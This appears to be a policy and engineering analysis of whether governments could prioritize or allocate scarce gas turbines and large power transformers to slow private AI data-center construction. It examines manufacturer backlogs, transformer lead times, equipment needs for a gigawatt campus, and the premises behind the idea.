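# Government allocation of scarce gas turbines and large transformers as a check on private AI data centers

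## Why AI data centers need turbines and transformers, and the argument for controlling them

Many new power supplies for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on gas turbines and large power transformers. A gas turbine burns natural gas to spin a generator. A transformer raises the voltage of electricity so that lines can carry it a long way, or lowers it so that machines can use it. Manufacturers of both have orders booked years ahead, and the companies that build AI data centers now compete with electric utilities for the equipment. A government could hold back private data centers without switching off anybody's power by putting its own orders first or limiting how much equipment certain buyers receive. How well this would work depends as much on engineering as on law.

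Engineers size power stations and data centers in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, which measure the rate at which energy is delivered. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that 100 MW is roughly what 75,000 homes draw. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear unit. A one-gigawatt campus running at full power all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, or 2% of the 416 TWh that *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives for all the world's data centers in 2024. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a load of about 131 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt would run some 760,000 H100s, but a campus built now would hold fewer chips because newer ones draw more power each.

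### From the generator to the chip

A one-gigawatt campus can buy its power from the grid. In that case, a gas turbine at a power station some distance away turns a generator, which produces electricity at roughly 13,000 to 19,000 volts (13–19 kV). That voltage is too low for long-distance transmission. Power is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so for the same power, ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. A generator step-up transformer beside the turbine therefore raises the voltage to that of the transmission lines, often 230 or 345 kV. Carrying a gigawatt takes a current of about 1,700 amperes at 345 kV, compared with 1.2 million amperes at the 480 volts common inside a data hall.

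The voltage has to come down again at the data center. According to Friedman's *Data Centers and the Grid*, a 400 MW campus needs its own substation with several 230 kV or 345 kV feeds and large step-down transformers. The utility also designs in enough spare capacity to keep the campus running if any one piece of equipment fails, a rule engineers call N-1. From the substation, power runs around the site at medium voltage (34.5 kV in Newkirk and colleagues' model), and much smaller transformers near each hall lower it to 480 volts.

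Batteries that bridge an outage come next, followed by the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. One rack of Nvidia's training chips draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Quartz (2026), so a gigawatt can power roughly 7,000 of them after accounting for cooling. Conventional racks distribute power at 48 volts, and converters on the trays lower it to about one volt at the chip. Song and colleagues point out that a one-megawatt rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts, which is why designers are moving to 800 volts.

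A campus with its own gas plant needs fewer voltage steps. In the version that Newkirk and colleagues model, the generator's 13–19 kV output is raised only to the campus network's 34.5 kV, then lowered to 480 volts in the data hall. Because the power doesn't cross a long line, there is no 345 kV stage, and the campus doesn't need the big substation transformers. It still needs the step-up transformer, and a developer that keeps a grid connection as backup needs both kinds. Builders choose this arrangement mostly to save time. A data center takes 18 to 36 months to build, while Song and colleagues estimate that grid work takes five to ten years.

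### What a gigawatt campus has to order

Gas turbines come in a few broad classes. Heavy-duty turbines are designed for power stations and can each produce several hundred megawatts. A 9.2 GW project proposed for southern Ohio could require 24 to 30 of them, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, or about 300 to 380 MW each. Many plants also use the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which adds roughly 50% more power from the same fuel. This arrangement is called combined cycle. Aeroderivative turbines are aircraft engines adapted for use on the ground. Most produce 30 to 60 MW, arrive largely assembled and start within minutes, but they burn more fuel per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant. Smaller industrial turbines, which produce about 5 to 40 MW, were originally made for factories and pipelines, and some data centers now run on rows of them.

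Transformers carry a different unit, the megavolt-ampere (MVA). In an alternating-current system the current can run slightly out of step with the voltage, and the part that is out of step does no useful work but still heats the windings. Makers therefore rate a transformer by voltage times current, whatever work the current does. The link between the two units is the power factor:

MW = MVA × power factor

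A campus that draws 1,000 MW at a power factor of 0.95 needs about 1,050 MVA of transformer capacity. The industry commonly defines a large power transformer as a unit of 100 MVA or more.

A rough calculation shows how the equipment a campus needs changes with its design. It assumes 350 MW heavy-duty turbines without the steam stage, 50 MW aeroderivative turbines, 300 MVA substation transformers, a generator power factor of 0.85 and one step-up transformer per turbine. It includes one spare substation transformer. For a campus that cannot rely on the grid, it also includes one spare heavy-duty turbine or two spare aeroderivatives.

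| For a 1 GW campus | Fed by the grid | Own plant, heavy-duty | Own plant, aeroderivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | 0 to 3, at a power station elsewhere | 4 | 22 |
| Step-up transformers | 0 to 3, about 410 MVA each | 4, about 410 MVA each | 22, about 60 MVA each |
| Campus substation transformers | 5, of 300 MVA each | none | none |

The builder of a grid-fed campus may never order a turbine. The utility or an independent generating company orders one, and only if existing plants cannot carry the load. Sometimes they can. An analysis that Song and colleagues cite found room on the US grid for 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of national peak demand, if that load accepted very occasional cuts in supply. Restricting turbines would therefore affect off-grid campuses directly and grid-fed ones indirectly. Restricting large transformers would mainly affect grid-fed campuses, because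 an off-grid plant made up of small turbines can use step-up transformers well below the 100 MVA threshold.

Gas turbines are also easier to reassign than large transformers. A turbine meant for one buyer can usually go to another, because the maker builds each model to much the same design for every customer. The main exception is the largest models, which spin in step with either North America's 60-hertz grid or Europe's 50-hertz grid, so a turbine made for one grid cannot be used on the other.

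Large power transformers are built to order. Each has two sets of copper windings around a shared steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of the voltages, so stepping 345 kV down to 34.5 kV takes a ratio of ten to one. The buyer specifies both voltages, the power rating, and the impedance, which governs how the transformer shares load with others connected in parallel and how much current flows in a fault. The buyer often also sets a maximum size and weight based on what the road or rail line to the site can carry. Engineers then design the unit, and workers wind the coils largely by hand. The core requires grain-oriented electrical steel, which Newkirk and colleagues list among the goods that have their own multi-year backlogs. A government that wanted to redirect transformers would do best to reassign places in the factory's schedule before design work starts, because a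 finished unit may not suit the new recipient's substation.

### The argument for control

A public AI project is a frontier AI effort that one or more governments run or sponsor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a case in which the US government takes direct control of developing AGI (roughly, AI that can do nearly all the paid work people do). Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the clearest reason a sponsor might want private expansion to slow, which is that even a short monopoly would let the project slow down or pause at a dangerous moment.

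Forethought would secure that monopoly by having member countries ban frontier training outside the project. It also suggests that governments could get around energy bottlenecks by commissioning power plants or ordering that energy be sent elsewhere, which is close to allocating equipment but not the same. A government without the votes for a ban might want a less conspicuous policy.

Nobody seems to have argued in print that turbines and transformers could be that instrument. People who want to slow AI have mostly chosen other tools. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centers. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) criticizes their proposal from the left as a shortcut. A June 2026 post, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, also finds serious drawbacks in moratoriums and prefers caps on the computing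 power that companies devote to research.

Those who write about the equipment tend to want private builders to get more of it. The Institute for Progress proposes using the Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the US president rank orders and allocate materials, to relieve the turbine shortage in exchange for better security at AI companies. Anthropic, itself an AI developer, asked in July 2025 for loans to expand turbine and grid-component factories and for strategic reserves of their products. The federal government already has legal powers over allocation, but it too has so far focused on increasing supply. *Trump's DPA Play*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a March 2026 order that gave the Department of Energy authority over contract allocation for energy needs, and presidential determinations in April that allowed federal support for making more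 grid equipment.

The case for turning it against private expansion is best treated as a hypothesis. It has five premises.

1. The equipment will stay scarce for years. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports. If factories caught up with demand, a buyer pushed down the queue would lose little by it.

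2. Private AI builders cannot do without it. The bar here is higher than it looks, because price hardly deters them. The Institute for Progress puts the yearly cost of electricity at about 5% of the yearly cost of the computing hardware, so a builder could pay double for power from some other source and barely notice. The substitutes would have to be slow or scarce themselves. That is far from settled: Newkirk and colleagues find that solar panels with batteries are the cheapest of their modeled options in 85% of US locations once they count the value of starting sooner.

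3. A government can change who receives it. It could place a priority rating on the public project's orders, which obliges a supplier to fill them before unrated ones when they conflict, or issue an allocation order that sets who may receive how much. Either way it needs a law that covers the purpose, and factories or importers within its reach.

4. The loss would fall on private AI builders, and soon enough to matter. Utilities and data-center developers are fighting over the same production slots, as The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* describes, so the buyer who loses a place could as easily be a utility that serves households. The delay also lies some way off. A turbine diverted today would have powered a campus years from now, and every campus already running would keep running.

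5. Control of equipment would do this better than control of electricity. A government could instead refuse grid connections or ration supply. Equipment control would have to beat those measures on something that counts, such as its reach over campuses that never touch the grid, or the harm it spares other users of electricity.

The first four premises together would establish that the method works, and the fifth would establish that a government should choose it over the obvious alternative. The premises are not independent, because a long shortage makes the queue worth controlling but also gives builders time and motive to find other sources of power. Evidence that the shortage will last therefore counts partly against the claim that builders cannot get around it.

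The effect also depends on whether the government uses a priority rating or an allocation order. A priority rating on the public project's own orders takes only the equipment that the project uses, so a small project would hardly slow anyone else. An allocation order could restrict private AI builders much more, but it would require the government to declare that they should receive less. Making that declaration in public would give up most of what made the method more attractive than a ban.

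## Gas turbine order backlogs and delivery slots

GE Vernova's 116 GW of gas turbine contracts consist of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of slot reservations (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). A firm order is a contract to buy a particular machine, while a slot reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule for a customer that has paid a fee but has not yet agreed to buy. News reports usually call the whole 116 GW a backlog, but only the firm orders fit the strict definition, which is equipment ordered and not yet received. How long the shortage lasts depends a good deal on how many customers with reservations go on to buy.

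### What a slot reservation commits a buyer to

A power plant developer needs a site, a gas supply, permits and a lender, which can take years to line up. Waiting until everything was in place to join the turbine queue would add several more years, so it makes sense to reserve a place early. Once the developer is ready, it signs a purchase contract and the reservation becomes a firm order. GE Vernova converted 10 GW of reservations this way in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, converting its 63 GW of reservations would take until early 2028, assuming nobody dropped out.

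Reservation fees vary by contract, and the makers disclose little about them. Siemens Energy's *Earnings Release Q4 FY 2025* counts these fees among the advance payments from customers that sharply raised cash flow at its gas business. Those payments also include money for firm orders, so they don't show the price of a slot. A customer that gives up a reservation normally loses the fee, but it doesn't have to pay for the turbine. Canceling a firm order usually costs more, because cancellation charges rise as the maker buys parts and starts machining.

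The contract also determines whether a customer can sell its slot, and a maker has good reason to require its approval for any transfer. Takao Tsukui, who runs Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' American subsidiary, told Nikkei in September 2026 that contract prices had risen about 20% in a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高*, 2026). A maker that takes back an abandoned slot can resell it at the new price, but if customers could trade slots freely, they would keep the increase.

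Rising prices and long waits also give developers a reason to reserve more turbines than they need. Suppose, for illustration, that the fee is 5% of a turbine's price, and that only one of a developer's three possible sites will get its permits. Reserving a turbine for each site would cost 15% of the price of one turbine, and the developer would lose the 10% paid for the two it didn't need. That is a small loss compared with starting a five-year wait after the permits arrive. The maker would have three turbines on its books for a project that needs one. Developers could also reserve turbines from two makers and buy from whichever delivers first.

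Nobody outside the companies can measure how often this happens, but reservations, where it can happen, have become a larger share of GE Vernova's total. Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says* (2025) reports that the company had 29 GW of firm orders and 21 GW of reservations in May 2025, so reservations made up 42% of the total. By June 2026, GE Vernova had added 66 GW, including 42 GW of reservations, which raised their share to 54%.

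### Why lead times and output figures disagree

Lead time is the time from order to delivery, so it excludes any time a customer spent waiting on a reservation. For example, a utility that reserved a slot in 2024, ordered in 2026 and takes delivery in 2029 has a lead time of three years, although it waited five. A new customer without a reservation may therefore wait longer than the published lead time.

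Siemens Energy gave widely different accounts of its backlog in 2026. In April a sales executive said the company was sold out and filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Argus' *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (2026). In June the company told analysts it was booked out to 2028, S&P Global reported. In August its chief financial officer, Maria Ferraro, told analysts that lead times across the company were three years or more, according to Utility Dive. These statements could all be true, because the company sells medium-sized turbines as well as large ones, and a figure for the whole range can be much shorter than the wait for a large turbine in the United States.

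The most useful number for a buyer deciding whether to join the queue is the earliest delivery date a maker still has open. Axios' *Gas demand creates turbine backlog and GOP dilemma* (2025) reported that GE Vernova was still discussing 2028 deliveries in March 2025. Sixteen months later, in July 2026, Martucci described reservations for 2031, which put the earliest open date about three years further out.

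Yearly output can also mean what a company shipped, what its factories could make, or what it would make in a year at its current rate. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year, and told investors that it was on track to reach an annualized 20 GW in the third quarter. Producing 116 GW would take almost ten years at the lower rate and less than six at the higher one.

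### Years of work at each maker

The table uses 20 GW for GE Vernova because shipments vary widely from quarter to quarter and the company has spent two years preparing its factories for that rate. For Siemens Energy, it uses the 15 to 16 GW that chief executive Christian Bruch said the company could deliver this year.

Mitsubishi's figure has to come from its order book. Utility Dive's *Mitsubishi's large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW* (2026) reports that the company sold 16 GW of large turbines in its 2025 fiscal year and that its backlog rose from 23 GW to 35 GW in about the same period. Deliveries must account for the difference, so Mitsubishi delivered roughly 4 GW:

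23 GW + 16 GW − 35 GW = 4 GW

| Maker, mid-2026 | Work on the books | Yearly output | Years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, firm orders | 53 GW | 20 GW | 53 ÷ 20 = 2.7 |
| GE Vernova, with reservations | 116 GW | 20 GW | 116 ÷ 20 = 5.8 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW | 15–16 GW | 69 ÷ 15.5 = 4.5 |
| Mitsubishi, large turbines | 35 GW | about 4 GW (estimate) | 35 ÷ 4 = about 9 |

The nine-year estimate for Mitsubishi is almost certainly too long. Its 2025 deliveries reflect the small number of orders it received several years earlier, and it has scheduled its newest orders for 2028 to 2030. To clear 35 GW by the end of 2030, it would have to deliver nearly 8 GW a year, about twice the estimated recent pace. The company plans to double its capacity from the 2024 level, so a wait of four or five years is more believable. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030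 amid AI, security demand* (2026) also puts delivery times at five years.

The rows aren't strictly comparable. GE Vernova's total includes aeroderivative turbines, while Mitsubishi's covers only large machines. GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative and 52 heavy-duty units in the second quarter. Utility Dive gives a single backlog figure of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and lists no reservations, so the company's full commitments may be larger.

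Results published in October and November show the same trend, but in money instead of gigawatts. GE Vernova's third-quarter orders rose 96%, excluding acquisitions and currency swings, to $29.3 billion, according to FinanzNachrichten.de's *GE Vernova* (2026). Its backlog grew by $20 billion from the previous quarter. Siemens Energy had a record year, with free cash flow before tax almost doubling to €8.8 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) raised its forecast of orders for the fiscal year by ¥346 billion, to ¥8 trillion. These totals cover each company's whole business, including GE Vernova's grid equipment and Mitsubishi's defense systems, so they can't substitute for newer turbine counts.

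### How much of the demand comes from data centers

Data-center developers place few turbine orders with Mitsubishi directly. Penrod (2026) reports in *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* that utilities and independent power producers, which build plants and sell the electricity, placed 94% of the company's new turbine orders in 2024 and 2025. Any orders from data-center developers are part of the remaining 6%, along with those from factories and all other customers.

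GE Vernova, using a looser measure, described about a third of its 21 GW of reservations in May 2025 as "aligned" with data centers, or about 7 GW. Eric Gray, who runs its gas power business, called data centers one of the smaller parts of the market and said industrial growth and electrification were behind most orders. That was early in the boom, when GE Vernova had less than half its present total. The company has since reported more than $5 billion of data-center orders in the first half of 2026, but those were for electrical equipment, not turbines.

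Siemens Energy's Bruch told analysts in August that so much capacity had gone to data centers and the United States that customers with other uses for turbines had put off their decisions. The company's management does not give a percentage for data centers.

Counting contracts misses most of the indirect demand from data centers, because the maker records a turbine bought to power a data center through the grid as a sale to a utility. Hiroshi Nishio, the chief financial officer of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, has attributed strong American demand for turbines partly to spending driven by new data centers. The 94% figure is therefore compatible with data centers driving a large part of Mitsubishi's sales.

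Starting from electricity demand gives a rough ceiling. Goldman Sachs expects US data centers to draw 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025, according to 凤凰网. That is 17.5 GW of new load a year. An off-grid campus with heavy-duty turbines needs about 1.4 GW of them for each gigawatt of load, counting a spare, so if every new data center had its own gas plant, the buildout would take about 24.5 GW of turbines a year:

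17.5 GW × 1.4 = 24.5 GW

Bruch thinks the world gas turbine market could reach 120 GW a year, with about half in the United States. On those figures, data centers could account for at most 41% of American turbine demand and 20% of the world's. The actual shares should be lower because many data centers will use existing power stations, solar panels or batteries, but they could rise if data center construction speeds up after 2027.

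A government that restricted only the turbines data-center companies buy in their own names would affect very little of Mitsubishi's production. To cover the rest, it would have to ask utilities which customers their new plants will serve, but a plant connected to the grid serves thousands of customers at once.

### Why output grows slowly

The hardest parts of a gas turbine to make are in the hot section, just behind the burners, where the gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal around it. The blades withstand this heat because air flows through narrow passages inside them and a ceramic coating shields the outside. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, some as a single crystal, because metal stretches and cracks more easily at the boundaries between crystals. The blades fit into heavy discs that only a few forges can make. A flaw in a blade or disc can wreck the machine, so a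 new supplier has to prove its process before a turbine maker will buy from it.

Gas turbines and jet engines need the same kinds of parts. Turbine makers use "many if not all" of the core component suppliers that serve the aerospace industry, which is also booming, according to an American Public Power Association article. Building another assembly hall won't raise a turbine maker's output if the foundries that supply it are busy with aircraft engines. Some makers have expanded their own parts production. Siemens Energy announced in late 2024 that it would add 61,000 square feet to a plant that makes blades and vanes, the fixed blades that steer the gas, according to Utility Dive.

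GE Vernova is raising output mostly inside its existing factories. By mid-2026 it had installed about 325 new machines, with some 400 due by the end of the year. Utility Dive reported that the company had hired hundreds of production workers by October 2025. Re-equipping an existing factory is faster than building a new one, but it takes time to train machinists and welders to work on turbine parts.

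Manufacturers also have financial reasons to expand slowly. Around 2000 they added capacity to meet a rush of American orders, but the orders soon collapsed and left the industry with far more factory space than it needed. Utility Dive's *5 year waits and rising costs* attributes that collapse partly to demand having come from a single sector. Turbomachinery Magazine notes that the industry was still managing overcapacity for much of the past decade. A factory that opens in 2030 has to recover its cost in the 2030s and 2040s, and nobody has ordered turbines for most of those years.

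Meanwhile, the shortage is profitable for manufacturers. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute found that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. That looks more like the cost of a finished plant than of the turbine alone. Either way, the increase adds $1 billion to the cost of each gigawatt. Nishio said in August that Mitsubishi was being "selective" about which projects it took and that new orders were becoming more profitable. GE Vernova returned more money to its shareholders in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and in November Siemens Energy announced up to €9 billion of additional share buybacks. The companies would probably put more of that money into factories if they were certain that high demand would last.

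They are still expanding, and most of the new capacity arrives between 2027 and 2030.

- GE Vernova plans to go from 20 GW a year to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. In March 2025 its capacity was only about 14 GW. A BNP Paribas analyst, Moses Sutton, thinks the step to 30 GW depends on firming up future orders, according to Jaffe (2026), in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.
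- Siemens Energy can make about 35 large turbines a year and plans to add 15 more in 2027. It plans to raise its capacity for medium-sized turbines from 80 units to about 100 by 2028.
- Mitsubishi plans to double its 2024 capacity for large turbines by fiscal 2030 and to spend more than ¥100 billion ($635 million) on plants in Japan and the United States. In 2025 Bloomberg had reported that the doubling would take two years. Either the plan has slipped or the two dates refer to different stages of it.

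If the planned expansions happen on time, the three companies' combined output would rise from about 40 GW a year to a little under 60 GW in 2030. This assumes that Siemens Energy's output grows in line with its unit counts, to around 21 GW, and that Mitsubishi's doubles from 4 GW to 8 GW. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year. The gap between that forecast and the three companies' output overstates the shortfall, because other companies will supply some of the turbines and the forecast may count whole power plants, including steam turbines. Even so, the figures don't indicate a surplus before 2030 unless demand falls a long way.

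GE Vernova said in January 2026 that it was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about making more turbines, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). Higher output would shorten the order queue that a later government might want to use as a check on private AI data centers.

### Whether the orders will last

There are a few signs that orders are slowing. The title of Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes them as slower, and GE Vernova's own target implies the same. The company expected to have at least 125 GW under contract at the end of 2026, 9 GW more than in June. If it ships 10 GW in the second half, it needs only 19 GW of new contracts in those six months to reach that target, compared with the 20 GW it signed in the second quarter alone. But GE Vernova's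 targets have been cautious before. In October 2025 it expected to finish that year with close to 70 GW, and by December it expected 80 GW, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*.

Mitsubishi's sales trend is harder to interpret. It sold 23 large turbines in the first half of its 2025 fiscal year, 12 in the second half, and 10 in the following quarter alone. With so few machines involved, a couple of large projects can sharply raise or lower the total for any period.

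The outlook after 2031 is much less certain. Chief executive Scott Strazik said in July that GE Vernova was more than halfway to filling its 2031 delivery slots but needed more time before it could describe the timing of contracts for 2032. Data centers face opposition in several US states, and 凤凰网 reports frequent delays and changes to construction plans. A developer whose campus is stalled has little reason to convert its slot reservation into a firm order.

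If data-center developers pulled out, other customers would buy at least some of the turbines. The buyers that Bruch described as postponing their decisions still want turbines, and he saw demand picking up in Asia and the Middle East. S&P Global expects Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam to add about 20 GW of gas capacity through 2030. Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, told investors in November that the effect would be "limited" if some of the projected demand never appeared. Bruch and Ito both sell turbines, however, which gives them a reason to play down the risk. Demand is also less diverse than a list of customers suggests, because many of the American utilities are buying partly for data centers.

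GE Vernova's order book gives a rough idea of how much the doubtful reservations matter. Suppose the company receives no new orders and its output rises in a straight line between its targets: 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 22 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 and 30 GW a year from 2030. If every reservation lapsed, the 53 GW of firm orders would keep its factories busy until late 2028. The work would last until early 2030 if half the reservations became firm orders, and until early 2031 if all of them did.

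The assumption that turbines will stay scarce is therefore well supported through 2028 and probably holds until about 2030. After that, it depends on customers who have paid a reservation fee but have not committed to buy. A government that wanted turbines in 2027 or 2028 would mostly have to take them from buyers with signed purchase contracts. If it could wait until 2030 or 2031, it would mostly displace reservation holders, some of whom may never use their slots.

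## Lead times for large power transformers

Transformers are also in short supply, but their backlog is harder to measure than that of gas turbines. A few companies make most of the large turbines and report their orders in gigawatts. Many more companies make transformers, which range from a can on a utility pole to a machine the size of a two-story house, and one size can be scarce while another is plentiful. American buyers wait about two and a half years on average for a power transformer and perhaps three to five years for the very largest. A data center campus mostly needs large transformers, though not the very largest, along with hundreds of small ones.

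### How manufacturers build a large transformer

The manufacturer's engineers turn the buyer's specification into drawings, which the buyer must approve. The engineers can seldom reuse an old design. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American clean-energy nonprofit RMI, puts the number of transformer types at more than 80,000.

A transformer's core is a stack of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. On a 60-hertz grid, the magnetic field in the core reverses 120 times a second, and each reversal wastes a little energy as heat. Steelmakers reduce that loss by rolling and heating the steel so that its crystals line up and it magnetizes easily in one direction. Workers then cut and stack the sheets so that the field runs in that direction.

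Paper insulates the copper conductors in the windings, and large transformers need wire made to exacting specifications. *Making the connection* (2025), a study of the American grid supply chain by the research firm Wood Mackenzie, lists the limited supply of this wire as a bottleneck.

The paper insulation soaks up moisture from the air and can fail at high voltage when damp, so workers dry the assembled core and windings in an oven, usually under vacuum. They then lower the assembly into a steel tank and fill the tank with oil. Engineers then test the unit at the factory with voltages well above normal, including short pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to take it apart for repair, then dry and test it again.

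The tank also needs bushings, the insulated tubes that carry the conductors through its wall. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year lead times for bushings alone.

Transport can add months to the lead time for a large power transformer. These units weigh 100 to 400 tons, and some need one of only about ten suitable railcars in the United States, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

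These steps don't explain why waits have grown so much. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average lead time at about 50 weeks in 2021. By mid-2025 the firm's average for power transformers was 128 weeks, although manufacturers were building them in much the same way. Most of the extra 78 weeks must therefore be time spent waiting for a factory slot or for materials.

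That gives a rough limit on what a government could gain by moving its own order to the front of the queue. It might save up to 78 weeks on an average unit, but it would still have to wait for design, construction and testing. It would also have to get bushings and wire early, or the order would be held up waiting for them.

### What the published lead times measure

Wood Mackenzie's averages come from a quarterly survey that groups transformers by type, not by voltage or size. It separates generator step-up transformers from other power transformers. The survey is good for following a trend, but an average for all power transformers is a poor guide to the lead time of a particular 345 kV unit.

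Lead-time estimates for the largest transformers are less well supported. pv magazine (2026) repeats a figure from analysts at the consulting firm PwC, and The Next Web attributes its figure to unnamed industry trackers. RMI gives a maximum wait rather than an average. *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, from the research firm Rystad Energy, gives only minimum waits.

| Equipment | Lead time | Source | Kind of figure |
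|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 | Survey average |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 | Survey average |
| Most power transformers | Over 12 months | Rystad Energy | Minimum |
| Largest power transformers | Over 24 months | Rystad Energy | Minimum |
| High-capacity units | Up to 4 years | pv magazine, 2026 | Analysts' maximum |
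| Large power transformers | Up to 4 years | RMI, 2026 | Maximum |
| Biggest units | 3 to 5 years | The Next Web, 2026 | Industry trackers' range |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformers | 46 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 | Survey average |

The figures are mostly compatible, since a wait of four years is also a wait of more than 24 months. Their age is a bigger problem. In July 2026, The Next Web still gave an average of about 128 weeks, the same as in Wood Mackenzie's survey a year earlier. The repeated number is weak evidence that the average stayed level over that year.

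Patrick Tarver, a broker who sources transformers from factories in several countries, denies that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine, in *Transformers in 2026*, that he could deliver a standard substation unit in any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. Other figures include part of the wait before that approval. Tarver also has a commercial interest in the claim, because he makes his living finding transformers for buyers who think they can't get them.

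Still, Tarver's explanation is partly plausible. He blames utilities for buying only from familiar manufacturers, and RMI also finds that utilities' preferred-supplier lists make it hard for new factories to win business. A private AI builder could buy from a wider range of manufacturers, but the local utility may own the substation or insist on approving whatever connects to its lines.

### What a one-gigawatt campus needs

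The largest transformers, at 500 or 765 kV, are used in the long-distance transmission network. A data center campus would seldom buy one, though its utility might need one to supply it with enough power. The campus substation uses units of roughly 100 to 400 MVA, and much smaller distribution transformers supply the data halls.

The number of substation transformers is the 1,050 MVA that a one-gigawatt campus needs, divided by the size of each unit and rounded up, plus a spare:

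number of units = (1,050 ÷ unit size in MVA, rounded up) + 1

This assumes that each unit can run at its full rating when another is out of service. A builder might instead divide the campus among three substations, each with its own spare.

| Size of each transformer | One substation | Three equal substations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MVA | 12 | 15 |
| 160 MVA | 8 | 12 |
| 300 MVA | 5 | 9 |
| 400 MVA | 4 | 6 |

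Five 300 MVA units is a reasonable central case, but if those were unavailable, the builder could use eight 160 MVA units, which more factories can make. That would require more land and more switching equipment, some of which is just as scarce. The Cobb County Courier article gives a lead time of about 151 weeks for high-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current when something goes wrong.

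A restriction on only the largest transformers would therefore be fairly easy to design around. A restriction starting at 100 MVA would cover every design in the table, although a builder could avoid it by using even smaller units.

The data halls would need far more transformers, 420 at an assumed 2.5 MVA each, before counting spares. Yao and Dvorkin (2026) estimate in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* that data center transformers contain about 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA), compared with 66 tons for conventional ones. On those figures, the 420 small transformers would contain roughly 290 tons of copper, about three times as much as the five large ones.

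Nationwide, new data centers would need a modest number of large transformers. Goldman Sachs's forecast implies 17.5 GW of new American data center load a year. If every new campus used the grid and followed the central case, the campuses would need about 88 large substation transformers a year. New power stations to supply them might need another 50 or so step-up transformers.

### Demand, imports and prices

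Wood Mackenzie estimated that the United States was short of 7,373 power transformers in 2025. POWER Magazine gives the firm's estimate of the shortfall as 30%, which implies annual demand of about 25,000 units:

7,373 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 25,000

Most of these transformers must be well below 100 MVA. If they were all that size, their combined capacity would be 2,500 GVA, about twice that of all the country's power stations together. Buyers of the largest units are therefore competing in a much smaller market than the one for all these transformers, and fewer factories can supply them.

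Wood Mackenzie estimated that demand for step-up transformers, a smaller group, was about twice the available supply in 2025. The shortage was 736 units, which implies demand of around 1,500. Demand had risen 274% since 2019, largely because each new solar or wind farm needs one too.

According to RMI, domestic factories met 20% of American demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of the demand for distribution transformers. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* puts the import share for distribution transformers at only 25% to 30%. By either estimate, the country depends far more on foreign factories for large power transformers than for distribution transformers.

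Utilities told the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, that a large unit can cost up to $10 million, plus hundreds of thousands of dollars to move. POWER Magazine reports that prices have risen since 2019 by 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up units. Materials account for only part of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* finds that manufacturers' margins on power transformers have quadrupled, as one would expect when buyers are bidding for factory slots.

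AI builders can afford to bid high for transformers. Five transformers at $10 million each would cost $50 million. The 760,000 H100 chips that a gigawatt could run would cost $19 billion at an assumed $25,000 each, so the transformers would add less than 0.3% to the cost of the chips. Builders could easily justify paying double for faster delivery. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Yury Dvorkin expects transformers to go first to "whoever can pay the highest premium."

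Private builders can therefore skip part of the queue today by spending money that a small utility doesn't have. Government control over slots could remove that advantage, which is a better argument for the policy than the length of the queue alone.

### Why new factories take so long to help

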